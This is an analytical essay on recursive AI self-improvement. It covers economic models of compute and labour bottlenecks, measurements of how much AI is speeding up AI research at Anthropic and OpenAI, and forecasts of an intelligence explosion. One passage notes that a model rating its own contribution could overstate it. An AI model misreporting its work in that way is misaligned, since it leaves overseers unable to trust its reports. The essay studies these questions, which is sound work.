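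*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gets around the problem by using elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Suppose that making software 1 percent more efficient raises an AI's capability score by 2 percent, and that a 1 percent higher score speeds up the discovery of new software by 0.3 percent. The strength of that loop is the product of the two elasticities, 0.6. Replacing the score with its square would double the first elasticity to 4 and halve the second to 0.15, leaving the product unchanged. The loop accelerates if this product is large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

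The shape of a capability scale, such as Elo or the ECI, therefore cannot settle the dispute on its own. Researchers have to measure how much one improvement in AI speeds up the next. If AI research gave returns as poor as Felten fears, there would be no intelligence explosion. But chess may be an unusually discouraging example, because Epoch's central estimate of r is lowest for chess, at 0.8.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

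François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a more general objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that a mind cannot become arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing, an environment and a culture. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". He also argued that a civilisation of billions of people, rather than any individual, builds AI, using books, computers and mathematics that took thousands of years to develop.

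Chollet also argued that self-improvement runs into obstacles that slow it down. When one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Larger groups are harder to coordinate, and researchers need longer training as knowledge grows. He thought science had advanced at a roughly linear pace despite using ever better tools, and he expected AI to do the same.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Chollet had argued that very clever people do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket does not show that people cannot reach the Moon. He also argued that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not necessarily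 much. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, started with no human games and surpassed the best players after three days of playing against itself.

Yudkowsky also used games to argue against the appeal to civilisation. In the chess match Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, so a single better mind might outdo many of them.

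The Go example is less persuasive for AI research, because a program learns the result of each game immediately, while every test of a training method requires training a model. The Kasparov match also supports Naam's doubts about parallel agents, because if thousands of minds add little to one, a company may gain little from running thousands of copies of an AI. However, Yudkowsky attributed the world team's defeat partly to slow communication between its members, and copies of an AI can exchange information far faster than people on a forum.

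The disagreement over friction is partly about how large it would be. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast but who had no faster computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast, because waiting for computers would waste 95 percent of the researchers' extra speed. At that rate, they would still make almost a year's progress in a week. Chollet gave good reasons to expect friction, but to show that an explosion is impossible, he would have needed a reason to expect far more friction than this.

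### Labour and compute in two formulas

Economists make guesses like Yudkowsky's precise with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. In AI research, the inputs include labour (L), meaning human and AI researchers, and experiment compute (K). The two formulas below weight L and K equally and set output, L and K to 1 at the start.

In the Cobb-Douglas function, the inputs partly substitute for each other:

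output = K^0.5 × L^0.5

If labour rises 100-fold and compute stays the same, output rises by the square root of 100, or tenfold. Each unit of labour then produces a tenth as much on average, but adding labour always raises output. Another hundredfold increase in labour would raise output another tenfold.

The second function makes the scarcer input much more important:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

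Here the same hundredfold increase in labour reduces the sum in brackets from 1 to 0.505, so output rises only 1.98-fold. Even infinitely many researchers could only double output, because they would have too little capacity to test their ideas.

The formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, σ, the measure that Nordhaus applied to labour and capital. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies use σ percent more compute per worker. The value of σ is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function and 0.5 in the second function. The table shows the increase in output for several values of σ, with compute fixed and the inputs weighted equally.

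| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Highest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the same reasoning to an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size.

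The result also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5 in the second formula, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about ninefold, and more labour alone could never raise it more than tenfold. A company could therefore make large gains in a year even with a strict bottleneck.

σ determines whether the loop can sustain itself on a fixed supply of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the conditions under which it can.

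- If σ is above 1, the usual threshold applies, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, compute's weight raises the threshold. With equal weights, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, more researchers eventually stop helping. Progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

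The higher threshold at σ = 1 does not apply directly to Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2. That range already accounts for a fixed supply of chips, so raising the threshold as well would count the same constraint twice.

### Why estimates of the elasticity conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared how much research compute each company used per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. A company that buys much more compute when it gets cheaper can probably use it in place of labour.

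When they counted raw compute, they obtained an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute an excellent substitute for researchers. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, they obtained −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

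A simple example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity is then 2. But if the company's largest model now needs 1,000 times as much compute, a full-sized experiment costs 100 times as much as before, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. The elasticity is therefore 0.5 when measured in experiments instead of compute.

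The choice therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments close to full size. Those who expect a bottleneck argue that researchers eventually have to use a lot of compute to test even good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often devote a large part of their compute to experiments, and cite work by Whitfill and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, on the bottleneck this could create. The transformer supports this worry because its advantage shows mainly in large training runs. But more or better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If AI became better than people at using small tests to predict the results of large ones, researchers could run more useful experiments on the same chips.

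Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments, which is what the second estimate is about. The first estimate uses better data, but it changed when they took the size of training runs into account, and it should not have. A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen research teams different amounts of compute and comparing their results.

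Compute will not stay fixed. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total computing power of the world's AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. Even if compute were a strict bottleneck, research effort could grow about as fast as that total, which more than triples every year. But if experiments have to grow along with the models, extra chips help only when companies do not use all of them to make the models larger. A strict compute bottleneck would therefore rule out an explosion through software alone, and the speed of any broader explosion would depend on how fast chips are built.

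A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours argued that removing a bottleneck that researchers had left out of their models could also make growth faster than they expected, if it has been holding back progress all along. Researchers who discover such a bottleneck usually conclude only that growth will be slower. The speaker's example was the slow communication between human brains, which AI systems might largely avoid.

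### Work that only people can do

Human labour remains a bottleneck as long as AI can do only part of a researcher's job. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes only ten times as fast. If AI does 99 percent, the limit is a hundredfold. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains the same result in the growth model by Aghion and colleagues. In that model, automating invention leads to runaway growth only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do some sufficiently important part, growth stays steady.

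This limit is severe at present, since METR found that people remain essential to the most important stages of training at Anthropic, but it could recede. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models two effects of better AI technology separately. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the human share soon limits the gains from efficiency alone, and further acceleration depends on how quickly that share shrinks. The paper deliberately leaves out limits from experiment and training compute, so an AI that could do every task might still have to wait for chips.

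Human work therefore prevents a fully self-sustaining explosion only while some of it is indispensable. The maximum speedup could rise sharply as automation nears completion. Going from 99 percent automation to 99.9 percent raises it from a hundredfold to a thousandfold, even though AI takes over less than another 1 percent of the original job.

### The need for data

Even with plenty of chips, an AI researcher needs data to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement between Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI. Davidson expects automated researchers to quickly improve sample efficiency, so that a system learns more from the same amount of data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of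 magnitude more practice.

A system that learned so efficiently could train mostly on synthetic data, which is data produced by AI. This already works well in mathematics and coding, where software can remove the wrong answers. Davidson expects that an AI able to learn many digital jobs this way would need only a small sample of human work to learn others.

Reed replies that AI research itself consists of many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the chip manufacturer, wearing a camera and explaining each action. He suspects it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin, and that the first attempt to train on them would fail. Many delays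 of this kind could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Companies that make training data now face a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated environments for training AI. One of its projects teaches models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and designing the tasks requires experts in attacking AI systems. He says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

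Human learning shows that much better sample efficiency is possible, but not that anyone will find it soon. But Reed's examples are more convincing for running a chip factory than for writing training code, much of which AI companies already have on record. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research by Ho and others suggesting that most past progress in algorithms has helped models use data better. If that continues, better software will relieve the data shortage. Transformer reports that the two sides disagree mostly about when AI will transform the world, with estimates from months to 20 years or more. The dispute over the data bottleneck is thus mainly about speed. The bottleneck could stop an explosion only if AI never learned to get the missing experience for itself.

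### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked for diminishing returns in AI research as a whole. They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, according to a November 2026 report on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

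This evidence is more relevant than evidence from drugs or farming because it concerns AI itself. It also fits an objection to METR's report on Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* says some readers observed that the company's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Progress that speeds up because a company buys ever more chips is weaker evidence of a loop than progress that speeds up with the same chips.

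But a rising price per unit of progress does not show whether r is above or below 1. Chip research also became less productive for decades, yet its r was about 5. The price also depends on what counts as a unit, as in chess, and it combines the cost of harder ideas with the cost of larger models. To separate the two, researchers would need figures on how much each company spends on researchers, data, experiments and training, which Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish.

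Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites two Epoch AI trends that show that whether AI is getting cheaper depends on which cost is measured. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, but the cost of training the leading language models, which go beyond earlier performance, has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

The second trend cannot continue for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes one way to postpone the limit, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. If the money still ran out, developers would have to make progress with roughly the chips they already had. This would directly test whether the loop can sustain itself, because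 software would have to improve fast enough to make up for the chips they could not buy.

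## How much AI now speeds up AI research

During 2026, AI companies and outside researchers began to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. The most thorough measurement, METR's, suggests that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. The margin of error is wide, and most of the evidence is secret. Much larger figures, such as eight times as much code or a twelvefold gain in productivity, don't measure how fast models improve. Researchers can write code far faster without producing much more research. Even if they do produce far more, models may not improve proportionally faster, because progress also depends on chips.

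### Code counts and staff estimates

The earliest figures came from counting code and asking staff. In its June post, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of it, while the engineers gave directions and reviewed the results. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

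Kwa (2026), writing for METR, estimated what the eightfold increase in code meant for research as a whole. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output under every economic model he tried. For example, if coding and all other work count equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption about the code is easy to doubt, since a model can produce many more lines than a task needs.

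Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. In the spring, Anthropic reported that its employees felt about four times as productive with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a strict meaning for this claim, called "serial labor acceleration". A fourfold acceleration would mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The paper called an acceleration that large very unlikely.

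METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. These problems do not all bias the result in the same direction, so they are a reason to give such surveys little weight rather than simply scale the answers down.

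### OpenAI's research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI published more direct evidence on how often its models completed research tasks inside the company, with and without human help. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. Naam reports that the task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time was also roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and about the same in July alone.

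Benchmarks had suggested that models could complete much longer tasks. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80 percent of coding tasks that take people three hours. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five extra points on the ECI double this time horizon. Naam uses it to calculate horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which are 16 and 44 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, had also put the horizon at about 11 hours by July 2026. Naam accepts that the tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is much too large to be explained by that difference.

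OpenAI's figures are strong evidence against AI's ability to do research alone, but much weaker evidence against its usefulness as an assistant. If a project needed 20 short steps in a row, and each succeeded independently 86 percent of the time, the AI would complete the whole project only about 5 percent of the time. A person working with it would have to step in about three times, and the AI could still save most of a day's work. A flat success rate can also hide progress, because staff may give a better model harder tasks of the same length.

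Naam returned to the subject in November with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which used newer data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap was widening. OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success had grown far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes part of the gap to how benchmarks are built, since tests that a computer can mark as passed or failed tend to contain tidier tasks than real work does. METR has also found measurement difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Naam's argument uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

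### Anthropic's index of who leads the work

Anthropic has published an index of how its staff and its models divide the work of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, according to Naam, but the graph showed no research tasks that it completed autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overrated its own contribution would have raised the score.

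In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But progress could slow, because companies are likely to hand over the easiest work first. The index could rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months and then take years to approach 100. As long as people do the last few percent of the work, they limit how fast the research as a whole can go.

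Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects that delegating tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. Suppose a researcher used to run two analyses a day and now has Claude run twenty. The index would change a lot, but the company would release its next model on almost the same date if eighteen of the analyses were not worth running, or if the model still had to wait three months for chips. The objection also applies to code counts. Answering it requires measuring how quickly the models themselves improve.

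### Two estimates of the loop's strength

Two estimates from September 2026 concern whether AI improves AI research enough for the process to sustain itself. Naam thinks this feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He stresses that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Cunningham and colleagues reached a less pessimistic figure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This can happen only if more capable AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

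They calculated that meeting this condition requires each extra point on the ECI to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From the gains that engineers report, they estimated that each point had raised it by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. Because these gains compound, a 15-point improvement in a year would make research 3.6 times as productive at 9 percent per point, compared with about eight times at 15 percent.

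Their estimate therefore puts the loop at about 60 percent of the required strength, while Naam's puts it at 10 to 20 percent. Both are below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but Naam's implies a much longer wait. Cunningham and colleagues describe their estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But their estimate relies on engineers' own reports, and if engineers overstate how much AI helps them, the true figure is below 9 percent.

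Neither estimate rules out faster progress today, since growing supplies of chips can sustain that pace even while the loop is below the threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's research from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They investigated whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any increase was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and records of how much the company's AI agents were used. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models, which it needed mainly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's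 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. This comparison avoids Narayanan's objection to counting delegated tasks, because it measures the models that the research produced. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the results of the alternative analyses.

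| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year. The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysing the data. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 years, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

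METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. This fits METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training by itself. However, METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

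METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence that any of them would significantly block progress during the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this part of the assessment because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How far the public can check it

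Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI trend but not the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions this affected. It says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

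Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a separate report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis and where it stands under its own safety policy. His reason for secrecy is plausible, but it means the company will want to publish less of the evidence for a feedback loop as that evidence gets stronger.

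There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It had expected a large acceleration to be surprising, given diminishing returns and the need for compute, so it was not looking for a result it already believed. It also disclosed that its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. But Anthropic controlled METR's limited access to that evidence while preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress might appeal to investors, although Anthropic's chief executive was also calling on the industry to slow down.

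### A steady acceleration or one large jump

The AECI trend is open to more than one interpretation because a single strong model can change its slope. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried two dates for the change in trend when calculating its spring figures. With the change at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the change at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Opus 4.6 came only two months before Mythos Preview, so the second calculation treated one jump of about eight points as a trend.

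Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR had another half-year of data and explained that its own estimate was higher because it included several unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The jump at Mythos may still explain part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change in slope afterwards, but not against this combination. The difference matters for forecasts because a lasting change in slope would continue, whereas Anthropic cannot count on repeating the jump every year if it was a one-off gain, perhaps from moving to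 a much larger kind of model.

METR lists other ways it could be wrong. It could be overstating the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be understating the acceleration because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because growth in the AECI has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world effects. For the wider question, the most serious of these doubts is the one about easily verified tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" ones. Choosing research questions is messy work, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at it.

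### The public trend and the September claims

The public ECI shows much less acceleration than Anthropic's internal index. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best public score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year, which is slightly faster than the trend but far from double.

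Part of the difference probably comes from what the two indexes contain. Todd could not get a clear explanation, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's top scores depend more on gains in mathematics. He would give Anthropic's index more weight because coding agents are more useful for starting a feedback loop. The public index also leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise did not change, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that conclusion.

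Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. Including other developers' models lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the doubling only reflects that low starting point. If Anthropic had really been slower than its rivals, some of its later gains could have come from adopting methods that others already used, without help from AI.

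The assessment makes several recent estimates look too low. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Narayanan's objection is also weaker for Anthropic, because the models improved faster as the company delegated more work. It still applies to other companies, where no outsider has made a comparable measurement.

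METR's result does not overturn Naam's findings about OpenAI, because the two measure different things. Naam looks at how long a task AI can finish unaided and finds progress far behind the *AI 2027* forecast, while Mowshowitz looks at the overall speed of research and finds it several months ahead. They can both be right if AI greatly speeds up researchers' work but cannot yet do research reliably on its own. METR's result also does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing throughout.

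### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A doubling also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

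In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version of Anthropic's risk report was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

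In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

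Her reading is reasonable, though the policy's wording leaves some room for doubt. Its comparison is with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025. If growth in that period was unusually slow, as METR considers possible, twice METR's baseline might still be less than twice the rate the policy specifies. The central estimate is so close to two that a modest change in the baseline would determine whether it is above or below two.

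### Cotra's step from double to tenfold

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software. Suppose that each used to contribute 5 points of progress a year. If the total doubles from 10 points to 20 and compute still contributes 5, software must contribute 15, three times as much as before. If software used to provide two-thirds of the progress, it has to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.
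2. Software research depends on experiments as well as researchers' work. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the increase in output. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, each improvement takes more work than it did at the start, so AI has to help even more to keep the pace up. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold.

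A tenfold speedup in her sense is as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed in the rest of the world. This differs from giving each researcher the help of nine more people, since a team of ten rarely does ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. It is the same kind of measure as Redwood's serial labour acceleration.

The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table shows the results of the first two steps for several values of that estimate, assuming that software used to provide half of all progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

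| Overall pace | Software progress | Researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by a value of 1.3 or 3, and the resulting answers differ almost tenfold. The answer also depends on the weights given to researchers' work and to experiments. If these were 0.7 and 0.3, tripling software progress would take about 4.8 times as much work, and if they were reversed, it would take 39 times as much. Cotra also treats points on a capability index as a measure of growth in effective compute, which is only approximately right.

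Another assumption is that compute for experiments kept growing at its earlier pace. METR's published conclusion about compute covers training, not experiments. If Anthropic also began running experiments on many more chips, part of the faster software progress came from those chips, and a smaller contribution from AI would explain the rest.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that faster coding does not remove the need for cluster time, power and clean data to test ideas. Cotra's second step already allows for this, since limited experiments are why so much extra work yields so little extra progress. But with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, instead of the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, extra work alone could not produce the 2.5- to 3-fold increase in software progress that Cotra considers reasonable. So if METR's central estimate and its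 attribution to AI are both right, the compute bottleneck is less strict than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI is also helping researchers get more out of each experiment.

Cotra notes that her tenfold figure agrees surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But these reports are weak support for her figure. They come from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. The Indian Express reports that the gain was twice what employees had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The newest model finished training only in September or October, so it can have contributed little to the past year's progress, most of which came while staff were reporting much smaller gains.

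### From one doubling to superintelligence

Cotra also argues that better AI should speed up researchers further, and that faster researchers should produce better AI sooner. Her article's subtitle is "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year."

A simplified calculation shows how the period could be so short. Suppose Anthropic has just made what would once have been two years of progress in one year, and its pace doubles each time it makes that much progress. The next two years' worth would take six months, then three months, then six weeks, and so on. All the steps after the first year would together take one more year. Chalmers's speed explosion is the same calculation with different starting figures.

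The calculation assumes that the pace will keep doubling after the same amount of progress, but METR's data show only one increase, with a wide margin of error. Each later doubling would also leave less time to train a model, so generation time would soon limit the pace unless training became much faster. Cotra's own third step also weakens the extrapolation, because every increase in pace makes the easy ideas run out sooner. She calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on the acceleration compounding.

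The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimated allows a rough check on that condition. They estimated that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each point to raise research productivity by 15 percent. The AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, so meeting that threshold would mean an almost 60-fold gain in a year. Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold gain, which is equivalent to 9 percent per point over 29 points. So even if the staff are right and the whole gain came in the past year, the loop would still be below the threshold. The check is only approximate, because the AECI and the public ECI are different scales and the threshold itself is uncertain.

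More recent gains may be closer to it. At 29 points a year, a loop in which each point raises research productivity by 15 percent would double it about every two months. At 9 percent per point, doubling would take a little under three and a half months. Anthropic's staff say their productivity doubled in "a few months" between Mythos 5 and the newest model, but "a few months" is too vague to tell the two rates apart, and the claim comes from the same informal polls.

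## Whether change comes in jumps or in small steps

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, its effects could still arrive gradually. "Gradual" can mean that the abilities of AI systems grow without sudden jumps or that the rest of the world adopts AI slowly, and either can be true without the other. Programmers adopted coding agents quickly, although the models behind them had improved fairly steadily for years. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic was an enormous jump in 1858, but it failed after about a month, and it took eight years to get another one working.

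The history of technology mostly supports both claims. Neither guarantees slow change, though, because steady growth can become very fast, and an AI company can use its own systems for research long before other firms adopt them.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

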